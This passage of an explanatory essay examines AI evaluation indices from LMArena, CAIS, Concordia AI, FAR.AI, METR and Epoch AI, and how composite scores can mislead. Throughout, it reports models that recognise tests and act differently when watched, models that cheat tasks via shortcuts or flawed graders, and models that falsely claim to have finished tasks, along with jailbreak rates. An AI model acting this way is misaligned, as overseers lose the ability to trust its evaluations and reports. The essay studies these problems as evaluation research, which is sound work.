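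The ranking gives some reason to think the incentive has weakened. In November 2026, Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503 points, the same score as the company's older Claude Opus 4.6. Either Anthropic is not tuning its models for these voters, or everyday questions no longer reveal the differences between strong models. In both cases, a lab could make a better model without moving up the ranking.

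Arena has also begun to measure risk. It released an Alignment Index alongside its October funding, which covers whether models take actions that users did not request, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI's models led the first results, with Claude Opus 5.5 sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍* (2026). If developers can test private versions against this index too, they could release the version that behaves best, or the one whose false claims users are least likely to notice.

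## The Risk Indices of the Center for AI Safety and Concordia AI

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and Concordia AI each publish a score for AI models called a Risk Index. CAIS launched its index in November 2025. Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise that works on AI safety and governance, launched its own in late 2025 as part of a platform for monitoring catastrophic risks. Both indices are composite indicators that combine test results, whereas LMArena's ranking depends on what voters like. Their makers' choices of which tests to use and how to combine the results can change which model looks safest.

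### What the two indices contain

CAIS itself runs each model on six tests and takes a plain average of the results. The average goes from 0 to 100, and lower is safer.

| Test | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | How useful the model is at answering biology questions that could help either a researcher or an attacker |
| Agent Red Teaming | How easily people can jailbreak the model, meaning get past its safeguards |
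| Humanity's Last Exam – Miscalibration | Overconfidence on difficult academic questions |
| MASK | How easily pressure makes the model give answers it "knows" to be false |
| Machiavelli | Scheming, exploiting and deceiving in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | Intentionally harmful actions in text-based adventure games |

When the CAIS dashboard launched, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 ranked safest on the risk index, with a score of 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked ninth, although it led both capability rankings. If CAIS had combined risk and capability into one ranking, readers could not have seen this difference.

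The score of 33.6 is hard to interpret by itself. A pound of toxic emissions is the same amount at any factory, but this score combines results on jailbreaks, misplaced confidence and conduct in games, and it isn't a probability. It is mainly useful for comparing models given the same six tests.

Concordia's first edition covered models from 15 developers in four areas: cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. In each area, a model gets a Capability Score and a Safety Score, which covers things like refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks and being honest. The Risk Index rises with the Capability Score and falls with the Safety Score.

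Concordia reported that, over the year before the first edition, the index rose by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks. These figures track the highest score any model had reached, which can't fall even if every developer improves its safeguards. Scores for the GPT and Claude families stayed low in all four areas. Those for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell in three of them, while Grok's rose sharply in loss of control and Hunyuan's in biological risks. A few models can therefore produce most of a headline increase. The highest score is still useful for assessing misuse, because an attacker can choose the most dangerous model available, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

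Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, covers two later editions. In May 2026 Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched version 2.0 of the platform and reported that the indices had risen "severalfold", with several models crossing a key threshold. Capabilities grew quickly in those months, but if version 2.0 also changed the tests or the formula, that change could have caused some of the rise, just as changes in method caused most of India's rise in *Doing Business*.

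Concordia also works for companies that it rates. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek did not review or veto the findings, and the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Staff of Concordia and the Chinese developer Z.AI jointly wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published the same month. The terms of the DeepSeek contract protect that one evaluation fairly well, but they can't remove a rater's interest in being hired again.

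### Deciding what counts as risk

The standard guide to building such scores is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC). Five of its ten steps matter most here: defining the concept, selecting the data, normalization, weighting and aggregation (a single step in the *Handbook*), and sensitivity analysis.

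CAIS and Concordia define risk differently. CAIS mostly measures how a model behaves, regardless of its abilities, while Concordia counts ability as part of the risk, since a model that knows little chemistry can't help much with a chemical weapon even if it never refuses. The table uses a simplified, hypothetical formula in which risk is capability × (100 − safety) / 100.

| Model | Capability | Safety | Risk from behaviour alone | Risk with capability included |
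|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and well guarded | 80 | 80 | 20 | 16 |
| Weak and poorly guarded | 30 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| The strong model's successor | 95 | 80 | 20 | 19 |

The strong model is much safer than the weak one on behaviour alone, but slightly riskier once capability is included. The strong model's successor has equally good safeguards, so its behaviour score is unchanged, but its risk with capability included is 19% higher. Better safeguards may not prevent such a rise. If safety improved from 60 to 70 while capability doubled from 40 to 80, risk would still rise from 16 to 24. Concordia's May and July findings could therefore both be right.

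Someone choosing a model for a customer-service desk probably wants the behaviour score. A government worried about the total harm people could do with AI has more use for the capability-based score. The two scores also reward different work. A developer can lower a capability-based score by removing a dangerous skill from the model or by adding safeguards around it. Concordia AI reported in October 2026 that offensive cyber abilities had been curbed in Kimi, a Chinese model family. A test of refusals might not detect that change.

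CAIS does let some capability in. A model can do well on the virology questions by refusing them or by not knowing the answers.

### Choosing the tests

Two benchmarks that seem to measure the same thing can give very different results. Concordia's first edition used two to test whether models refuse harmful biology requests. On SciKnowEval, 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of the requests. On SOSBench-Bio, only 15% did, and 35% of models refused fewer than a fifth. Safeguards would look mediocre in an index that used only SciKnowEval, but if it used only SOSBench-Bio, many developers would seem to have barely any.

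Machiavelli and TextQuests raise a different difficulty, because both put the model in a story. A model that robs a merchant in an adventure game may simply be playing the game, as a person would be. Both tests rely on the assumption that a model's choices in fiction are evidence of what it would do with a real email account. That may be right, but the two tests make up a third of the index, so the index depends heavily on it.

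The result of even a simple jailbreak test depends on how hard the attacker tries. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful capabilities, reports the chance that a model's safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* put that chance for chemical misuse at 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 of them would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once against Gemini 4 Neon and a 25% chance against GPT-6.2 Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. Still, the single-attempt figure is a better measure of the risk from a casual user than from a determined one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar gap on the safety benchmark AILuminate. Several leading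 models earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse when people tried to jailbreak it.

Test makers also face gaps in the data. Gray Swan's tracker has results for 54 models on chemical misuse but only 20 on reward hacking, which here means cheating to complete an ordinary task. Anyone averaging the two would have to drop 34 models or guess their missing results.

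### Putting results on one scale

Some tests count successful attacks and others count correct answers, so an index has to normalize them, as the World Bank did with measures in days and money. Often the first step is to make a higher score mean either safer or riskier on every test. Concordia reports MASK so that a higher score means a more honest model, and CAIS has to reverse the scale because a lower score on its index means a safer model.

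The choice of zero is less obvious and affects any percentage change. Concordia found that the best score on WMDP-Cyber, a test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year. Measured from zero, that is a rise of 28%. But the test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses at random would get about 25. Measured from 25, the rise is 44%. The share of wrong answers fell by 61%. All three figures are correct, and a journalist looking for a striking number could use any of them. The 31% rise in Concordia's cyber index also depends on the choice of zero, and it doesn't mean that cyberattacks became 31% more likely or more damaging.

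CAIS's six tests all fit on a 0–100 scale, but a point means different things on different tests. It might be one more successful attack in every hundred, or a gap one percentage point wider between a model's confidence and its accuracy, and a plain average treats these as equally bad.

### Stated and effective weights

The *Handbook* makes clear that equal weights are also a judgement, because they treat every component as equally important. Even with equal weights, the components may not influence the index equally. If an index gives equal weight to two tests, one with scores spread over 40 points and the other over 4, the first test will have more effect on the differences in overall scores.

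| | Test with a 40-point spread | Test with a 4-point spread | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 20 | 34 | 27 |
| Model Q | 60 | 30 | 45 |

Q is the safest model on the second test but still loses by 18 points. The second test can move the average by at most 2 points, so it can't change the order of any two models more than 4 points apart on the first. If results on the two tests are unrelated and their distributions have the same shape, the first test accounts for about 99% of the variation in the average, even though its stated weight is 50%.

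In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013), Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli proposed measuring a component's effect on a composite score by estimating how much of the score's variation would disappear, on average, if that component were held fixed. They applied this method to six well-known composites, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that a component's stated importance was often very different from its measured effect. They also found that, because components tend to move together, often no set of ordinary weights could give them their intended importance. In CAIS's index, for example, scores on the two tests set in fiction might well rise and fall together and so act as a single large component.

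One possible fix is to stretch the scores on both tests to run from 0 to 100, which would tie P and Q at 50. This would also give a 4-point gap as much influence as a 40-point one, even though the smaller gap may be mostly noise or too small to matter. When nearly every model does well on a test, it may be reasonable for that test to stop affecting the ranking.

Unequal weights at least make the judgement visible. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the safety plans of twelve developers on 65 criteria, with published weights at several levels. In such a scheme, a criterion worth 10% of a section worth 25% counts for 2.5% of the total. Outsiders can check the arithmetic and object to it. A company can also work out which criterion would add the most points for the least effort.

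CAIS and Concordia probably disagree mainly because Concordia counts what a model could do, which CAIS mostly doesn't. As with the ESG raters, differences in weights are unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

### Averages and worst results

Averaging lets a good result on one test offset a bad result on another, which the *Handbook* calls compensation. Suppose three tests cover help with biological weapons, jailbreaks and dishonesty, and a lower score is safer. Model A scores 30 on all three. Model B scores 75 on biological weapons and 5 on the other two, so it averages about 28 and ranks as safer than Model A.

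| Way of combining the scores | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 30 | 28.3 | B |
| Worst result | 30 | 75 | A |
| Geometric mean of the risk scores | 30 | 12.3 | B |
| Geometric mean of the safety scores (100 − risk) | 70 | 60.9 | A |

B has the better average, but its worst result is much worse. Most people would presumably not want a model's honesty to make up for its help with biological weapons.

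The geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, is a common compromise because a very low score drags it down. This penalizes a very bad score when low scores are bad. On CAIS's index, where low scores are safe, it rewards a very safe score instead and gives B an even bigger lead. A designer who wanted to penalize very bad scores would have to reverse the scale first.

Lopsided models like B are plausible. Stanford HAI reports that in recent studies, training meant to improve one quality, such as safety, fairness or privacy, consistently made others worse. If a model's virology score rose from 15 to 75, its six-test average would rise by only 10 points, and its results on the other tests could offset that increase.

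If an index counts only each model's worst result, a test that is much harsher than the others will determine the score of nearly every model, and the other tests will have almost no effect. The method makes sense only if a 60 on one test is about as bad as a 60 on another.

Another gap in CAIS's average is that none of the six tests penalizes a model for refusing a harmless request. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a newer index that also gives models credit for helping with harmless requests, which should stop a model from doing well by refusing everything. The index uses four public tests and a new one that checks whether models still refuse when someone tries common jailbreak techniques.

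Dashboard designers can also publish results without combining them into one score. Gray Swan lists results for each of 17 benchmarks, with a separate report on each of 78 models, so a good result can't hide a bad one. But readers have to decide for themselves how much each result matters, and a journalist in a hurry may report only the most alarming one.

### Checking whether the ranking holds up

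Sensitivity analysis means redoing the calculation with other reasonable choices to see what changes. For example, model A's average is always 30, while model B's is 5 + 70*w*, where *w* is the weight on the biological test. They tie when *w* is 35.7%. With equal weights, *w* is 33.3% and B ranks as safer because its average is lower, so adding less than two and a half percentage points to the weight reverses the order. With equal weights, they would also tie if B's biological result were 80 instead of 75, so a small measurement error could determine which model journalists call the safest.

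A dashboard could publish the result of such checks as a range. B might be listed as "first or second, depending on the weights", which is more accurate than a single rank. If a model ranks first by its average, by its worst result and under several sets of weights, readers have much better reason to trust its position.

This kind of analysis can't detect a test that measures the wrong thing. If all six components missed some important risk, the ranking could be stable and still misleading.

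### Safety tests that track capability

In a 2024 study called *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, several of them at CAIS, examined whether safety benchmarks measured anything apart from general capability. They combined each model's results on standard capability tests into a single score, did this for dozens of models, and checked how closely results on each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely, including ETHICS, which tests moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. Developers can use such benchmarks to present gains that come entirely from building a more capable model as progress in safety, a practice the study calls safetywashing.

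More capable models are better at identifying what is right, but scores on Machiavelli, which tests what a model chooses to do, did not improve with capability in the same way. Ren and colleagues recommended tests like Machiavelli, which separate safety from capability.

The Center for AI Safety followed its own advice in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from accuracy. Researchers first ask a model a question neutrally to find out what it "believes", then pressure it to say something else. A model that is simply wrong doesn't count as lying. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Concordia AI's first edition found something similar. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, scored far higher on capability than other models but about the same on safety.

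The miscalibration test in CAIS's index is a harder case. Suppose a model states 80% confidence in every answer but gets only 10% right, a gap of 70 points. If its successor states the same confidence and gets 70% right, the gap shrinks to 10 points, and the successor's Risk Index would be 10 points lower if nothing else changed. The improvement is partly real, because people can rely more on the new model's stated confidence. But the new model may be just as overconfident on questions that are as hard for it as the original questions were for its predecessor.

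Progress in capability can therefore lower CAIS's index through this test while raising Concordia's directly.

### Models that recognize a test

In the same newsletter that announced Claude Opus 4.5 as the safest model on the Risk Index, CAIS reported that Anthropic's own audit had found tendencies towards dishonesty and "evaluation awareness", or recognizing when it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score will make it look safer than it is. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it. Models learn from text that includes descriptions of well-known benchmarks, and developers train them in many artificial settings that reward certain conduct, so they could easily learn what a test looks like and what it is for.

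The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concluded that it had become more common for models to tell tests from real use, and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that within a few months, some Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones. The finding came from the lab Neo Research and covered models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). The DeepSeek model's reasoning about one scenario included a statement that the scenario was probably fictional.

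Recognizing a test doesn't always make a model look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it the correct purpose of the test changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. The gaps between tests and real work were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. A model that thinks a safety test is checking its persistence may ignore a warning it would heed in real work.

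A small experiment on two Anthropic models found a change that made the newer one look better. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took the shortcut, no added line | Took the shortcut, with the line |
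|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Adding the line doubles the newer model's lead from 23 points to 46, although neither model has changed. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary coding task with a flawed grader, so it may behave well only on tasks that look like obvious traps. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that mentioning a test makes no difference. The difference between the models may fully explain the conflict. But the added line also mentioned agent behaviour, a fairly strong hint about the test's purpose, and OpenAI found that knowing the purpose is what matters.

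Recognizing a test can change how models rank on a composite index, because it helps one model's score, hurts another's and leaves a third's alone. Taking ten points off every score would not change the ranking. Publishing the weights or keeping the questions secret won't fix this uneven error. OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and real use directly, but outside raters would find that hard to copy because they don't have records of how people use the models.

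### A minimum standard

In July 2026, the research nonprofit FAR.AI took a different approach to safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks four leading models by how hard it is for an attacker to find a reliable way past their protections in high-risk areas such as biology and cyberattacks. It also introduces a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that any leading model should withstand. FAR.AI built the standard entirely from defences that some developers already use.

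Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack in the test, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not. FAR.AI estimates that the effort needed to defeat the models differed more than a hundredfold. It argues that everyone's security depends on the weakest available model, because an attacker who fails against one model can try another. An average across models would therefore be the wrong way to summarize security.

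A model that fails the standard cannot make up for it by being honest or well calibrated. A standard also gives a company a specific thing to fix, whereas a move from ninth place to seventh could have many causes. Poorly rated firms in the KLD studies improved most when they had cheap ways to do so, and FAR.AI says that every weakness it found has a known defence. Safeguards are therefore a promising area for a public score to change conduct, although it is too early to know whether the lagging developers have responded.

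A model that fails against a known attack definitely has a problem, but one that passes may still be vulnerable to attacks outside the test. FAR.AI warns that its results assume a low-effort attacker, and that an expert could find many more vulnerabilities in some models. It also kept some attacks secret, which makes it harder for developers to patch only the vulnerabilities the test covers.

Developers can also stop improving once they reach a pass mark, as companies may have done with KLD's threshold for charitable giving. FAR.AI guards against this in two ways. It ranks models as well as passing or failing them, so a developer can still gain by exceeding the minimum, and it plans to raise the standard as attacks and defences change. But because the standard draws on what the best-defended companies already do, it can rise only as fast as those companies invest in better defences.

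Concordia has also worked on thresholds, in a framework with the Shanghai AI Laboratory that sorts models into three zones. Models in the green zone are fit for routine use with monitoring. Those in the yellow zone need stronger protections and a controlled release. For those in the red zone, the developer must suspend development or deployment until it has reduced the risk. When release depends on a score, a company has far more reason to care about the last few points below the threshold than about any others.

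## METR's time-horizon chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The best-known trend line in AI is the time-horizon chart from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit of about 30 people in Berkeley, California. It plots the length of software task that each new model can complete, but doesn't measure the models' safeguards. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes the chart as an obsession among AI researchers and Wall Street investors. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, puts models' results on dozens of benchmarks onto one scale. People often rely on one of the two when arguing over whether AI is moving dangerously fast.

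### How METR calculates a time horizon

A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long people take to do it, that the model completes with a given probability, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* to express AI performance in terms of what people can do, because a percentage on a benchmark means little to most readers.

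METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. The version of the chart used until May 2026 had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a program that checks the result. Skilled professionals attempt each task, typically about four times in total, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so successes of two hours and eight hours give four hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's estimate instead.

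The model then attempts each task six times. METR's staff look for runs in which it cheated the checking program, and rescore them. Finally, they fit a logistic curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the human time. A more capable model has a higher *a*, and *b* measures how fast the odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

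*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two points determine the whole curve, on which each doubling of task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57. The last two rows of the table extend the curve to thresholds that METR does not report.

| Required chance of success | GPT-5's time horizon |
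|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 30 seconds |

The 99% figure is rough, because METR would need many more very short tasks to measure it properly. But a headline writer could fairly describe the same model with "two hours" or "25 minutes". These differ by a factor of 5.5, which represented about 17 months of progress at the chart's long-run doubling time of seven months. The choice of threshold affects the trend much less, since the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates.

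The 50% success rate is also an average across tasks, and a model's chance of completing a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 fails a two-hour task, asking it to try again will often not help.

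METR's logistic curve is a convenient choice, not a theory of how models solve problems. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared it with a curve in which success decays exponentially as human time increases, using problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles. The two curves ranked the models almost identically and gave horizons of the same order of magnitude. But the horizons depended on which people supplied the times and on the kind of problem, so they summarize performance on one benchmark and are not fixed properties of the models.

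### How the Epoch index links different tests

Any one benchmark is useful for only a short time. A weak model and a very weak one both score 0%, and a strong model and a very strong one both score 100%. Epoch AI gets round this by joining about 40 benchmarks together with *item response theory*, a statistical method that estimates test difficulty and test-taker ability together on one scale. The method comes from educational testing. In Epoch's version, a model's expected score on a benchmark is

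score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s·(C − D)))

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *s* is a slope for how quickly scores on that benchmark go from low to high. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch's software looks for the values of *C*, *D* and *s* that best fit all the scores it has.

The formula can compare models that have never taken the same test, which a plain average like that of the Center for AI Safety cannot do. Suppose model X takes only an easy test, model Y takes only a hard test, and both score 50%. Model Z takes both tests and scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, Z's capability is 2.2 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1.4 below the hard test's. The hard test is therefore 3.6 units harder, and Y is 3.6 units more capable than X. The formula predicts that X would score only about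 3% on the hard test.

The comparison between X and Y depends entirely on Z. If Z's developer had trained it on the hard test's questions and Z had scored 50%, the hard test would look easier and Y's lead over X would shrink to 2.2 units, although neither X nor Y had changed. With 40 benchmarks and some 200 models, one contaminated result distorts the comparison much less. Contamination across many models would be harder to notice.

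The formula does not fix the size of a unit or the position of zero. If Epoch added 100 to every capability and every difficulty, the predicted benchmark scores would stay the same. In an early version, the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 was roughly 0.6 units, about what leading models gained in a year. On Epoch's current scale, which puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, the same gap is about 13 points. GPT-5's score therefore does not mean that it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

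Equal steps on the index may not be equal gains. With a slope of 1, a rise in score from 50% to 73% and a rise from 73% to 88% each count as one unit, but only because Epoch assumes an S-curve of that exact shape. Another curve might fit the scores about as well and make the second step bigger, though it would probably leave the models in much the same order. A ten-point gain also may not matter equally everywhere on the scale. One might bring slightly better exam answers, and the next might let a model run an experiment on its own.

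Small differences near the top may be noise. In Epoch AI's scores up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led with 154.0, followed by Gemini 3 Flash with 152.9 and GPT-5.2 with 152.0. The interval for GPT-5.2 ran from 149.0 to 157.0, which includes the other two models' scores.

The Epoch index climbs fairly steadily while METR's time horizons rise sharply, but much of this contrast comes from the units. In METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon is *a*/*b*, which has the same role as capability in Epoch's. A model family that gains a fixed amount of capability every year therefore has its time horizon multiplied by a fixed factor every year. Someone can make the same progress look gradual by plotting capability, or explosive by plotting the time horizon.

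Both measures show AI progress speeding up. Epoch found that the best score on its index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and that growth in METR's horizons had sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch also proposes using its index as an early warning that AI is speeding up its own development. In simulations, the index could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months. Google DeepMind, whose models are in the index, funded the original work and contributed researchers to it.

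### How well the trend holds up

METR treats the human completion time for each task as exact, though it often rests on a few attempts or one person's estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating these times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The horizons themselves were much less stable. METR ignores failed attempts when it averages human times, which makes hard tasks look quicker than they are. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's testers were all faster or slower than typical professionals by about as much as one person differs from another. For GPT-5, that range runs from one hour to more than five.

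The trend is more reliable than the levels because an error changes the doubling time only if it differs between short and long tasks. If METR had recorded twice the true time for every task, every horizon would double, but the trend line would keep its slope. ErnestScribbler describes an error that might affect the slope. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make the times for long tasks too short and recent models' horizons too low. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the chart shows. Testing this would require data that METR has not published.

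Nguyen and Fithian tested a different assumption implied by METR's curve, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed results for 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that the relationship between human time and difficulty was a straight line. It was close to straight over most of the range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task was hardly harder for AI than a 3-minute one. A model could go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small improvement. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger improvement, although both are tenfold increases and look the same size on METR's chart.

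The flat stretch mostly affects older models, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of these models' revised horizons fell outside METR's published margins of error. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and they found that the time humans needed for a task predicted its difficulty for AI well across the whole set of software tasks. They cite other work in which human time was a poor predictor for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. A time horizon for "AI in general" would therefore have a much weaker basis than one for software.

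### Why long tasks are hard to measure

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and by early 2026 it was running out of them. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change an estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20.

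Progress on an ordinary benchmark appears to stop once models approach full marks. On METR's chart, progress can instead appear to speed up, because a model that passes nearly every task can be given almost any time horizon longer than the hardest tasks take. The 12-hour estimate was twice that of the previous leading model, released two months earlier. Lee points out that nobody could tell whether this apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

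Longer tasks are the obvious remedy, but they are expensive. The longest task in the old set took people about 30 hours. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and METR's usual four attempts would cost at least $32,000. Lee doubts that many experienced programmers would take a month away from their jobs to do one. Nguyen and Fithian add that the roughly straight-line relationship between human time and AI difficulty might not hold for longer tasks. In May 2026 METR warned on the chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

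On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones related to AI research. Performance on tasks that a program can check has kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an *MIT Technology Review* article.

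Results on tasks that need judgement were weaker. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff did not consider any of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

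A doubling time for judgement would be much harder to establish. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to measure precisely. Experts have to read and grade each answer, and they may disagree. Judgement also has no natural unit like hours, because a good research idea can take a minute or a year.

### Naam's objection

The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google had published on how well AI performed their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. A second comparison used the extrapolated frontier for 1 September 2026, which was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's estimate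 of about 9 minutes.

In these comparisons, Naam used time horizons extrapolated from Epoch index scores, not horizons that METR measured. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours implies a 50% horizon several times longer, and METR had already called measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

METR also never claimed that its horizons would carry over to ordinary work. In its 2025 blog post introducing the measure, METR said that models could not reliably handle even fairly low-skill computer work such as remote executive assistance. On its tracker page, it warns that horizons across all economically valuable tasks will probably range over several orders of magnitude. A factor of 33 or 41 is about one and a half orders of magnitude.

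The 80% threshold also makes the gap look larger. METR's tasks all have a checkable solution, but an employee's request might be impossible, or too vague for anyone to fulfil. Suppose 15% of the tasks given to GPT-5 were impossible at every length. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, it would have to succeed on 94% of the possible ones. Its 80% horizon would drop from 25 minutes to under 5, while its 50% horizon would drop only from 137 minutes to 88. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, it would have no meaningful 80% horizon. Naam responds to the point about impossible tasks in an addendum, but any comparison at 80% is very sensitive to how many there are.

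His other finding casts more doubt on the trend. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. If horizons on real work were always 40 times shorter than on METR's tasks, they would reach any given length later but still double as fast. A widening gap would mean that they also double more slowly. Four months is short, though, and staff may give better models harder jobs, which would hold down the measured horizon.

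Naam is right to criticize using the chart to forecast when AI will automate real research. He does not show that METR mismeasured its own tasks, and he credits METR with recognizing the gap between those tasks and real research and working to improve its benchmarks.

### How the chart reads in the press

Soon after the chart appeared, Marcus complained in *The latest AI scaling graph* that social media posts had extended a finding about software to tasks in general, which the paper had not done. Similar complaints continued into early 2026, when *MIT Technology Review* ran an article by Grace Huckins that called the chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. METR's Sydney Von Arx told Huckins, in a passage that the journalist Derek Thompson quotes, that people were reading too much into the chart in several ways.

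One of the original paper's main authors made the same complaint in a January note (METR, 2026), writing that many people overstate how precise the measurements are. The table compares some common readings of GPT-5's horizon with METR's explanations.

| Common reading | What METR's figure supports |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 can work alone for about two hours | It has about a 50% chance on tasks that take a person two hours, and usually finishes much faster than the person |
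| It can do half of all two-hour office jobs | The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and checkable answers |
| It can do what an experienced employee does in two hours | The fair comparison is with a new hire or contractor who doesn't know the project |

News reports also equate longer tasks with better AI. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that, according to METR, AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months, but METR had found that the length of tasks AI could complete doubled. On GPT-5's curve, a model with twice the horizon would succeed on 64% of the tasks that GPT-5 completes half the time, which is a real improvement but not one that many people would call twice as good.

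Even the doubling time varies between reports. Coast FM gave seven months in February 2026, and Newsroom America gave four in November. Each figure roughly matches an estimate from August 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In a two-year forecast, doubling every seven months makes tasks about 11 times as long, while doubling every four months makes them 64 times as long.

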